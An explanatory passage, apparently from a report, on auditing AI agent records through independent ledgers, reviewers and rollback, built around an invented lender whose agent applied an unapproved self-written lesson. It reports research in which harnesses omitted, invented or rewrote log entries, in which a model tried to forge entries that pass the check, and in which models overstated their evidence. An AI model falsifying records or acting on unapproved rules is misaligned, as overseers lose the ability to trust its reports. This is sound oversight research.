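Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second writer, a party or component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In their sandbox, one part of the second writer sat between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply. Another part logged every process the harness started and every file it changed. The researchers call the combined entries a ledger.

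A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Items found only in the ledger are omissions, and items found only in the record are inventions or rewrites. Each record format needs a short rule for splitting the file into items, and most need a list of exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself.

The cleanest test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had dropped those calls. The researchers later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules, which brought the totals to 116 of 122 alterations caught and no false alarms on 140 unaltered records.

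In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations in new records, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records under the exceptions named in advance. That number fell to 1 only after the researchers read those records and added more exceptions. A lender should expect a similar period of adjustment. Even with no false alarms in 140 records, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6 per cent, or roughly 300 false alarms in 12,000 decisions.

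Dai and colleagues also attacked their own method. They gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that would pass the check. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence did. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in a second round failed.

In another experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed both to the model and in the record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The log of processes exposed all 11 of these false reports because it had each test's real exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The equivalent at the lender would be a harness that gave the agent 4 months as the applicant's time in her job when her application listed 40. Everything the model received and wrote would match D-11204, and only the application itself would show the error.

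All this evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a sandbox, with five harnesses and one operator. Coding suits the method because tests pass or fail and files change in ways a computer can log. A loan decision produces fewer such traces, and some of those are in other companies' systems. The comparison also does not check the prompts that a harness writes. The ledger stores them, though, so the lender could add a rule that compares the "retrieved" field of D-11204 with the text that reached the model on 14 July.

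### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The comparison shows whether two accounts of a run agree. A forum usually wants to test a broader claim, such as that a person approved every new lending rule. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the earlier work by Nian and colleagues from single actions to claims like this one. To be auditable, a claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. There are three possible verdicts:

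- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action it covers broke the policy.
- It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers, and each of those actions complied.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao illustrates these with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments in March 2026, each of which needed prior approval for its recipient and attachment. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway each write a separate log.

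For one email, all three logs agree and the email complied. For a second, the agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the approval server's complete log contains no approval, so this email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. A third cannot be judged because the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour. The signature on the agent's log is valid, but the log lists only three emails, while the gateway shows four. The fourth cannot be judged either, because a person might have sent it from the same account.

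Zhao then argues that a party's own log can never support a claim of full compliance. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints do not change this, because the agent would have signed the same two entries either way.

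The argument is valid, but it requires a higher standard of proof than ordinary audits do. Auditors sample, ignore small errors and accept evidence that is less than certain, and Zhao deliberately leaves those practices out. A well-kept log from a lender with no history of omissions can still show that the lender probably complied. The proofs also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, whereas Dai and colleagues made a harness do both. The possibility of invented entries matters less when an auditor finds a contradiction, since a lender has little reason to invent an entry that counts against it.

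This asymmetry is useful to the complaints office. If the lender claims that a credit officer approved every lesson before it took effect, the entry for L ("approval: none") contradicts the claim, provided that the approval records for the period are complete. If the lender then deletes L and claims that no other unapproved lesson has influenced a decision since February, its own log cannot support that claim, however carefully it sealed the entries, and somebody would have to check what the model received.

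### Second writers for a loan decision

The lender does not have to build all of this from scratch, because other parties already keep records of parts of the same decision.

| Second writer | What its record can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text the harness sent, including L, and the model's reply | Whether the facts in that text were true |
| Credit bureau | When the lender requested a report, and what the report contained | How the agent used it |
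| Mail gateway | That the lender sent a refusal, and when | Why the agent declined |
| Payment system | Every loan paid out and every repayment | Refusals, which involve no payment |
| Applicant | The application she submitted and the refusal she received | Lesson L, which nobody showed her |

The payment system would be a good check on the 20 loans behind L, including the 3 defaults, but it cannot show whether the log is missing any refusals. To find missing refusals, the lender could compare its decision records with the applications that arrived through a portal run by another company. It should match individual application numbers, because totals can agree by accident. If the log were missing 12 refusals and contained 12 invented decisions, both totals would still be 12,000.

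The model provider's copy is the most informative about L. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs within 24 hours, and every one matched their ledger. In the later runs of the other two harnesses, however, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. A complaints office that asks about a call a month later may find that the provider has deleted its copy.

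The applicant's copy can be stronger than a letter. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever submits an event receives a signed commitment to the log as it then stood and passes it on to an auditor. The lender could likewise give each applicant a signed receipt for her decision record, along with the log's current root. If the lender later changed its July records, any applicant with a receipt from that month could demand a proof that the lender could not produce. A receipt does not show that the record behind it is true, but the applicant knows some of the facts and could object if the record gave her four months in her job instead of 40. However, most people throw such receipts away, and only those who complain will use them.

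Storage is a small part of what a ledger requires. In the GPT-5.5 runs of *Hearsay*, the ledger needed only 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, although it took up 2.78 times the space of those records in the form the researchers stored it. The core mechanism was about 230 lines of code. Preventing the harness from bypassing the ledger took more care. In one early attempt, the confined harness could not download a list of model settings, so it used a lower output limit, and seven runs ended after a single model call. The researchers had to repeat the test. A lender that adds a gateway should check that the agent still makes the same decisions behind it.

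Keeping a second record of each decision also duplicates people's financial details. Zhao recommends that this record hold only the fields needed to reach a verdict, and that access and storage time be limited. An application number, a time and a result would be enough to test whether the log is complete. Testing whether L was in the context requires the full text, at least for a sample of decisions.

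### Shared control and collusion

A second writer adds little if the same people can change both records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator. The ledger in *Hearsay* has the same limit. The harness could only add to its own entries, but the database owner could have removed that restriction or emptied the table. The provider's copies mattered because the operator could not alter them.

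In Zhao's email case, the firm's IT staff export the gateway log and its identity team exports the approvals. Both groups are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, which is enough to catch a faulty agent or a careless team. But they aren't independent of the firm, whose management could instruct all three groups to hide an email. The applicant's dispute is with the lender as a whole, so at least one of the groups writing the records should be outside the lender.

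Outside parties can also collude, and some have reasons to. The lender is a customer of the model provider, and a company that sells witnessing is paid by the businesses whose logs it vouches for. Zorz reports that the developer of halo-record hopes to fund it through such a service. Using several writers with different interests makes collusion harder, because a lender that wanted to hide L's part in a refusal might persuade one supplier but would have to persuade the others too.

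Schneier and Kelsey proposed a way to spread this control with little overhead. Machines that keep separate logs periodically enter each other's latest hash into their own logs. A few competing lenders could exchange hashes every evening without revealing anything about their customers. A lender could then rewrite its July records only with the help of every competitor that had stored its hashes. But this protects only against later changes, and the competitors would not know about events that the lender never logged.

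### Draft logging formats

Several bodies are drafting formats for agent logs, but none of the drafts discussed here is a finished standard. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. Each record contains a hash of the previous record. The signature and outside timestamp are optional.

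The draft recommends that an independent component, such as a gateway, record an agent's actions instead of the agent itself, except at the two lowest of its five trust levels. Sharif's reason is that the independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is true if an outsider runs the gateway, but a lender that runs its own still has the same incentives to omit or alter them.

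For high-risk systems, the draft also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, so that the log can provide evidence that authorisation came first. But whoever writes the entry also fills in the field that marks it as written beforehand. An outside timestamp is better evidence if someone can compare it with another party's record of when the action happened. Because the draft allows only hashes of inputs and outputs in the log, a checker would need to get the original application and credit report elsewhere.

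AIMS, another draft at the same organisation, requires logs that reveal tampering. According to Zhao, the minimum fields in these logs include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so an auditor could not tell from them whether an approval covered the message the agent sent. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

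Zhao wants such guidance to go further, because a duty to record events, like the one in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. Under Zhao's proposal, each deployment would name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. For the lender, those classes should include adopting a lesson as well as approving or refusing a loan. If the lender compared only the records of loan decisions, it could find all 12,000 in order and still miss the event on 1 February that changed how the agent made those decisions.

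## Who reviews the records

The entry for lesson L was in the invented lender's store from 1 February, but apparently nobody read it until an applicant complained in August. A hash chain and a second writer would have made the entry more trustworthy, but they would not have ensured that anyone read it.

The delay matters because L stayed in force throughout. Suppose the agent retrieved L in 900 of its 12,000 decisions since February, and 240 of those 900 were faulty, meaning the agent declined someone it should have approved under the lender's credit policy. (The 900 and the 240 are invented.) That is roughly nine wrongful refusals a week over about 26 weeks.

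### Seven possible reviewers

| Reviewer | What it can see | What prompts it to look | What it can compel | Where its interests lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Everything, at once | Alarms, falling performance | Any change to the agent | Keeping the agent running and defending its own work |
| Internal risk and audit staff | Most systems, on request | An audit plan or an incident | Answers from staff, and a stop if the lender allows it | Controlling risk, but on the lender's payroll |
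| Outside auditor | What the contract provides | The contract or a legal deadline | Little, beyond refusing to sign | Professional reputation, and being hired again |
| Regulator | Published material and what it demands | Complaints, news, inspections | Records and penalties, within its legal powers | Protecting the public with limited staff |
| Court | What the parties produce | A lawsuit | Disclosure and compensation | No stake in the result |
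| Affected person | Her application and the refusal | The refusal | Nothing directly | Strong, but mostly limited to her own case |
| Another AI system | What its operator gives it | A schedule, or every new record | Nothing, unless software acts on its verdict | Depends on who chose the model and wrote its instructions |

The operating team has the best access to the records but may have little reason to read them. It probably watches for software errors, slow responses and rising defaults. L caused no errors, and refusing loans cannot increase defaults. Anyone on the team who did read L would also be judging an admission policy that they or their colleagues had set up.

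Internal risk staff can use the same systems but did not build the agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. A credit risk officer could meet that condition if the lender doesn't pay her by loan volume. But she would still be an employee, and might hesitate to record that her employer had wrongly refused 240 people.

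The applicant doesn't know that L exists, but her complaint can set off a review by someone who can see more than she can.

### Access inside, independence outside

The main advantage of internal review is speed. A risk officer who read every new lesson within a week after it took effect could have stopped L after about nine wrongful refusals. An annual outside audit the following February would have come after about 480. The officer can also question the engineers and rerun old decisions, while an outsider may have to negotiate for a copy of the data.

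Outside review is valuable because the lender has a stake in what the review finds. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an organisation should not be the only one to decide whether its system is safe enough, and that an independent checker is neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it. A regulator meets that standard, though it usually sees less and gets involved later, but an auditor hired by the lender does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues also observe that outside evaluators of the leading AI laboratories can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

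The lender can combine internal and outside review. A risk officer could read each lesson as it appears, and an outsider could check a sample of her reviews against records that the lender does not control, such as the model provider's copies. The outsider would need far less data than to audit every decision, and the officer would know that someone might check her work.

### What New York's hiring law produced

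Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

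Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers had open jobs in the city at the time, and of those, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, so they may have missed some.

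These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. An employer can fall outside the law if it gives the tool's score no more weight than some other criterion, even if a competitor using the same tool is covered. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the resulting problem that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

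Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because they knew of no public register. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Some employers or auditors had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Another report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

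Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a low impact ratio. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 20 people who had not stated their sex, all of them women. It would then have selected 40 of 120 women, or 33 per cent, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that many tools could fall below 0.8. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass such audits and still discriminate.

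Auditors' access was limited too. Most employers lease these tools, and according to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor can typically examine the vendor's software or training data directly. An audit of this type would also be a poor way to find L. It might show that the lender's agent refused more women than men, but it would not trace the difference to a sentence in the store.

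### What the city's regulator found, and what it missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that, when the law passed, it had received no new resources to make up for this. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

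The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's work up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the results, reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and that three-quarters of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The shortage of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

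The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The audits were public, so better access to the companies cannot easily explain so large a difference. The department had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it may have lacked method and expertise more than information. However, nobody had fully investigated the 17 potential violations.

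The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt say the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, but *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no such power.

Enforcement may since have become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes a new commissioner with more money and staff, a new analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. But in August, City & State (2026) reported that a follow-up by the Comptroller found the city still had no complete inventory of even its own agencies' AI tools. Reviewers are unlikely to ask for the records of tools missing from the inventory.

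### Crash data that the plaintiffs could not get

A court can order a company to hand over its records, but the other side first has to know which records exist. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a Florida jury decided in 2025, shows how long it can take to find out. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S hit a couple standing beside a parked truck, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and had looked away to pick up his phone.

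Within about three minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a file of video and other sensor data to Tesla, according to Electrek (2025), a news site about electric vehicles. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by the *Washington Post* reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, traces what happened to each copy. The car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did after a crash. A Tesla engineer's testimony suggested that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in the central database too, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

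About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a drive but told him that the data on it was corrupted. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent years trying to get the crash file from Tesla. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them, and turned to a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. He worked from a copy of one computer's contents and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and a confirmation that Tesla had received the file in 2019.

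The jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and liable for $243 million in damages. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it themselves. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial.

After the file was recovered, the jury still had to decide who was to blame. Tesla argued that the video showed the driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the car detecting the danger and failing to warn him.

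The plaintiffs succeeded because the police happened to have kept the hardware. The loan applicant has nothing similar, and a lawyer would not know from her refusal letter to ask for L. The lender could help lawyers identify such records by publishing a list of the kinds its agent keeps, including stored lessons and retrieval logs. Even so, a lawsuit can take years, and the model provider may delete within weeks the only independent copy of what the agent read.

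### How well AI systems review other agents

An AI system can read all 12,000 decisions, which no person at the lender has time to do closely. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether someone has told it what to check.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a verifier called Sauron that decides whether an agent's run met each criterion on a list. One component searches the log and the final state of the files for evidence, and another checks each piece against its source before the verifier can rely on it. The researchers tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that are correct. A judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

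Sauron cost about $3 per task in this test. At that price, checking all the lender's decisions would cost about $36,000, although a loan decision is probably shorter than most of these tasks.

In a second test, the researchers planted faults in some runs and compared them with clean versions. Sauron caught 97 per cent of the faults and flagged 2 per cent of the clean runs. At the same rates, the lender would get:

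```
0.97 × 240    ≈ 233 correct flags
0.02 × 11,760 ≈ 235 false flags
```

About half of the flags would be wrong because faulty decisions are rare, but a person would have only 468 records to read instead of 12,000. Real results could be worse, since planted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

The verifier also needs the right criterion. If the lender asked whether the agent had followed its stored lessons, all 240 faulty decisions could pass. If it asked whether the context included any lesson that a credit officer had not approved, all 900 decisions that retrieved L should fail. The lender could run this second check with a simple database search and no language model, provided the "retrieved" fields were accurate.

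### Finding the mistake without a checklist

AI reviewers are much less reliable at finding the step where an agent went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on failed runs by groups of agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original methods named the right step in 25.5 per cent of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8 per cent on the other.

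Several groups have since built specialised tools. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looks for evidence of errors and classifies each one by what became of it. *RecordRoute* (2026) trains a model on labelled failures. The tools' tests differ, so the scores below are not a ranking.

| Tool | Test | Right step named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *FALAT* | Who&When, shorter automatically generated runs | 46.0 |
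| *FALAT* | Who&When, longer hand-crafted runs | 29.1 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Average over several benchmarks | 34.1 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Coding runs of about 120 steps | 24.4 |
| *RecordRoute* | Sets of tasks absent from its training | 82.0 |
| *RecordRoute* | Agent frameworks absent from its training | 49.0 |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) prompted a range of models directly on Who&When and found that larger models were not consistently better at attributing failures. On the hand-crafted runs, the commercial models it tested did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

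A high score can be misleading. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and the labels placed the failure at that point. The rule fell to nearly chance level on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, but only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. *RecordRoute* scored 49.0 per cent overall on unfamiliar agent frameworks, against 49.4 for always naming the last step, and the lender's own harness would be unfamiliar to most tools.

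Newer benchmarks are harder to pass by guessing. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 runs that succeeded until researchers introduced an error. The Traverse benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has 1,423 real runs, including 538 with no mistake, so it also tests whether a reviewer reports errors in correct runs. TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, requires reviewers to identify every error and its type, and contains 841 errors across 148 runs. Sauron beat TRAIL's own judge on all three of its quality measures.

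These tests all check for a mistake inside the run under review. In D-11204, the agent followed lesson L, and the mistake was in the 1 February session that produced L. An AI reviewer would also need the records behind L, because from the July session alone it might find nothing wrong or blame a correct step.

An AI reviewer isn't automatically independent either. Sanayei and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges can favour their own output, so the lender should not rely on the model that made the decisions to review them. In *Hearsay*, models also overstated how well their evidence was corroborated. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using automated monitors to rank runs for review, not as a substitute for review, because most alarms are false when failures are rare.

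### How many records to read

With 240 faulty decisions among 12,000, each randomly chosen record has a 2 per cent chance of being faulty. The reviewer wants a sample of n records to include at least one fault with a probability of 95 per cent, so the chance of including none must be at most 5 per cent:

```
0.98^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3, so n = 149
```

If 2 per cent of records contain a fault and the reviewer recognises only half of the faults she reads, each record has a 1 per cent chance of revealing one. She would then need to read 299 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault.

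The store can reduce this work. If it identifies the 900 decisions that retrieved L, and all 240 faulty decisions are among them, the chance of finding a faulty decision in each record reviewed rises to 240 / 900, or about 27 per cent.

| Where the reviewer samples | Records needed if she spots every fault | Records needed if she spots half |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 decisions | 149 | 299 |
| The 900 that retrieved L | 10 | 21 |

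At 20 minutes a record, reviewing 149 records takes about 50 hours and reviewing 10 takes just over three. The "retrieved" field therefore makes review practical, as well as letting reviewers trace individual decisions.

But the smaller sample works only if someone already suspects L. If nobody does, the reviewer could draw ten records for each stored lesson, starting with lessons that nobody approved and that lead to refusals. A store with 30 such lessons would require 300 records. Reading them would take longer than reading 149 at random, but it would give her a 95 per cent chance of catching each lesson that did as much damage per use as L.

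She should still read some random records, because the 900 will not include faults with other causes. They also will not include wrongful refusals that the agent copied from earlier ones, such as D-10877, without retrieving L. She can find those by searching for decisions that retrieved a refusal based on L.

A sample with no faults gives limited reassurance. After 149 clean records, the lender could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 2 per cent of its decisions were faulty, so there could still be nearly 240 wrongful refusals.

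The figures for the imperfect reviewer also assume that she misses faults independently, but the lender's 240 faults have a common cause. If she regards short employment as a good reason to decline someone, she will probably accept all 240, however many records she samples. Rerunning a few records without L would help her more than reading more of them.

### Duties that make a review happen

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person should own every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. They wrote mainly about companies that build frontier AI, but L is such an instruction. Under their proposal, a named person at the lender would have had to take responsibility for L before the agent could apply it.

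The lender also needs a named reviewer who is not the owner. If the duty belongs to "the risk team", each member can assume a colleague has read the new lesson. The reviewer needs a deputy, because the agent keeps writing lessons while she is on holiday.

Complaints should not be the only trigger for a review. The lender could also require one whenever the agent writes a lesson that can lead to refusals, or when the agent has used any one lesson in 100 decisions. L would have reached 100 in about three weeks. Notes on formatting could skip review unless someone reported a problem, which would keep the reviewer's workload manageable.

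Missing the deadline needs to have a consequence. If nobody has reviewed a lesson within a week, for example, the harness could stop retrieving it automatically. The lender would then lose the use of some sound lessons when its reviewers fell behind, which would give it a reason to hire enough of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI laboratories publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. For L, the lender's figures would be a single overnight session to build and about six months to check.

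The reviewer must be able to suspend a lesson without permission from the operating team, since otherwise she can only recommend suspension. Suspension is easy to reverse, so the lender can give this power to a fairly junior employee and leave the final decision to someone more senior. The reviewer also needs protection from retaliation. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line without being punished.

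Finally, the review needs its own record, which the operating team should not be able to edit. If the lender had followed these rules in February, the entry might have looked like this (also invented):

```
id:         R-0001
type:       review
opened:     2026-02-02 09:00
trigger:    lesson L can lead to refusals; approval: none
reviewer:   J. Hill, credit risk officer
deadline:   2026-02-09
examined:   lesson L; outcome records of 20 loans;
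            10 old applications rerun with and without L
finding:    3 defaults in 20 do not establish a rate above 10 per cent
action:     lesson L suspended 2026-02-04
response:   operating team disagrees; wants L kept during further testing
decided by: head of lending, 2026-02-06; suspension stands
```

The record should include the disagreement because a later reader may want to know whether anyone defended L and why. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. If a year of reviews changed nothing, every lesson may have been sound, or the reviewer may have approved whatever she received. The lender could find out which by testing her as the Comptroller tested New York's hotline, adding a lesson it knows is faulty to a copy of the store and seeing whether she suspends it.

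## Correcting a faulty lesson and the decisions it affected

Suppose the complaints office at the invented lender concludes in August that lesson L was faulty. Deleting L would not help the 240 people the agent wrongly declined, and it would leave their refusals in the store, where the agent can copy them. Rollback has to cover the store, the past decisions and the people those decisions affected.

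### Suspend first, then search

The lender should start by suspending L, so that the harness stops retrieving it but the audit trail keeps it as evidence. Someone should then check that L no longer reaches the model, because a command may not do what its name suggests. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the coding agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it, and permanent deletion is a separate step.

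Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, recommend withdrawing everything derived from a bad entry before repairing any of it. In their tests, skipping this step roughly halved the repair time but left every affected entry in use during the repair. For the lender, the whole procedure would be:

```
1. Suspend L.
2. Find every decision that retrieved L.                      900
3. Withdraw those decisions, and any lessons derived from
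   them, from retrieval.
4. Rerun the decisions without L, oldest first.               240 change
5. Make the unchanged decisions retrievable again.            660
6. Find later decisions and lessons that drew on the 240,
   and repeat steps 3 to 5 for them.
7. Reopen every changed decision and tell the applicant.
```

The order in step 4 matters because the agent may have read an earlier refusal as well as L. The agent retrieved D-10877 when it made D-11204, so if D-10877 is one of the 240, the rerun of D-11204 should leave out both L and D-10877. Step 6 catches refusals that the agent copied without reading L, and lessons that repeat L's mistake through error reproduction. The search can stop at an unchanged decision, because the store would have contained that decision even without L.

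The lender also has to define "change", since the agent's answers vary from run to run. The result for D-11204 is clear, because the agent declined it in 19 of 20 reruns with both entries present and in 2 of 20 with neither. A fall from 12 declines to 8 could be due to chance. The lender should still reopen many such cases, because an unnecessary review takes perhaps 20 minutes, while a missed case leaves someone wrongly refused.

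The figures of 240 and 900 are invented, but at least one experiment found a similar proportion. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant 24 facts, 6 of them wrong, and let it store conclusions before they corrected the errors. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. But removing outdated conclusions from memory raised accuracy on the questions they affected from 90.7 to 99.6 per cent.

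In the experiment, a model also recorded only the entries that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, these links led to about half of the dependent conclusions but at least 95 per cent of those that needed repair. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two-thirds. The lender could ask a model which retrieved entries mattered to each decision, and first rerun the cases where the faulty lesson did. It should still log every retrieval, because the experiment used simple true-or-false rules and a model's judgement may be worse on loans.

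### If the harness did not log retrievals

Without the "retrieved" field, the lender could not pick out the 900 decisions and would have to rerun all 12,000.

| | Retrievals logged | Retrievals not logged |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to rerun | 900 | 12,000 |
| Total runs, with 20 for each version | 36,000 | 480,000 |
| False changes, if 1 per cent of unaffected decisions appear to change | About 7 | About 118 |
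| Hours to redo every decision by hand, at 20 minutes each | 300 | 4,000 |

The reruns would also be less reliable, because the lender would have to guess what the agent had read. The lender could reduce the work by rerunning only applicants with under six months in their job, the group L describes, but this could miss others because the agent may have applied L loosely, for instance to someone with seven months. A vaguer lesson, such as "prefer applicants with stable employment", would not define a clear group to rerun.

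Using the log, the lender could have credit officers decide all 900 cases again instead of rerunning the model. That would take about 300 hours, and it would work even if the provider had withdrawn the model.

Small gaps in the log can leave many affected entries in use. When Zhao, Dai and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the links between entries, 17.7 per cent of the affected entries stayed in use. Removing 5 per cent left 61.8 per cent in use. Losses would be about this large if finding each entry required about 19 intact links, since 1 − 0.99^19 is about 17 per cent. Finding a decision for which the AI read L directly requires only one link, so losing 1 per cent of the retrieval entries would hide about 9 of the 900. Losses would be larger among lessons and decisions several steps removed from L.

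### Effects that the lender can only compensate

Ding and colleagues point out that "rollback" covers three increasingly difficult operations: restoring stored information, unwinding a partly finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system.

| Effect of L | Can the lender reverse it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| L and lessons derived from it are in the store | Yes | Suspend them |
| An application is still in progress | Mostly | Stop the refusal letter and decide again |
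| The agent refused a loan in July | In part | Make a fresh decision, though the loan will be late |
| The applicant took a dearer loan elsewhere | No | Pay the extra interest |
| The applicant lost a flat because the money did not arrive | No | Compensate her for the loss |

If a faulty lesson had made the agent too lenient, the lender could not simply cancel the loans, and some borrowers would already have debts they could not repay.

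Repair can also cause new harm. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 finding by Zheng and colleagues that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a request that has already taken effect, such as a payment. The lender therefore needs a record of every outside action, and restoring the agent must not erase that record.

If rerunning a decision with the lesson corrected gives a different result, that is a reason to reopen the case, but not to approve the loan automatically. A credit officer needs current information about the applicant, but should not hold against her anything that the refusal caused, such as arrears on a more expensive loan she took out instead.

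Most of the 240 do not know that anything went wrong, so the lender has to contact them. The letter should explain that the agent applied a rule nobody had approved, that the lender has reopened the decision, and how to claim for losses. Someone who no longer wants the loan may still have a claim. The lender should record all this in a new entry and leave D-11204 as it was (this entry is also invented):

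```
id:             X-0001
type:           correction
time:           2026-08-20 11:15
about:          decision D-11204
cause:          lesson L, suspended 2026-08-12
reruns:         19 of 20 declined with L and D-10877;
                2 of 20 declined with neither
status:         reopened; assigned to a credit officer
applicant told: 2026-08-21
remedy:         under discussion
```

### The survey's five invariants

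Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works, of which 27 offer some form of rollback. None of the works from before 2025 does, compared with 9.5 per cent of those from 2026. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

The survey proposes five invariants, which are conditions that should hold whenever a system changes or uses its stored information.

| Invariant | Requirement | Example at the lender |
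|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | An entry may influence an action only under a current permission, which can narrow but not silently widen | L needs permission to change credit policy |
| Scope non-expansion | No operation silently widens where an entry applies | A lesson about personal loans does not start to affect mortgages |
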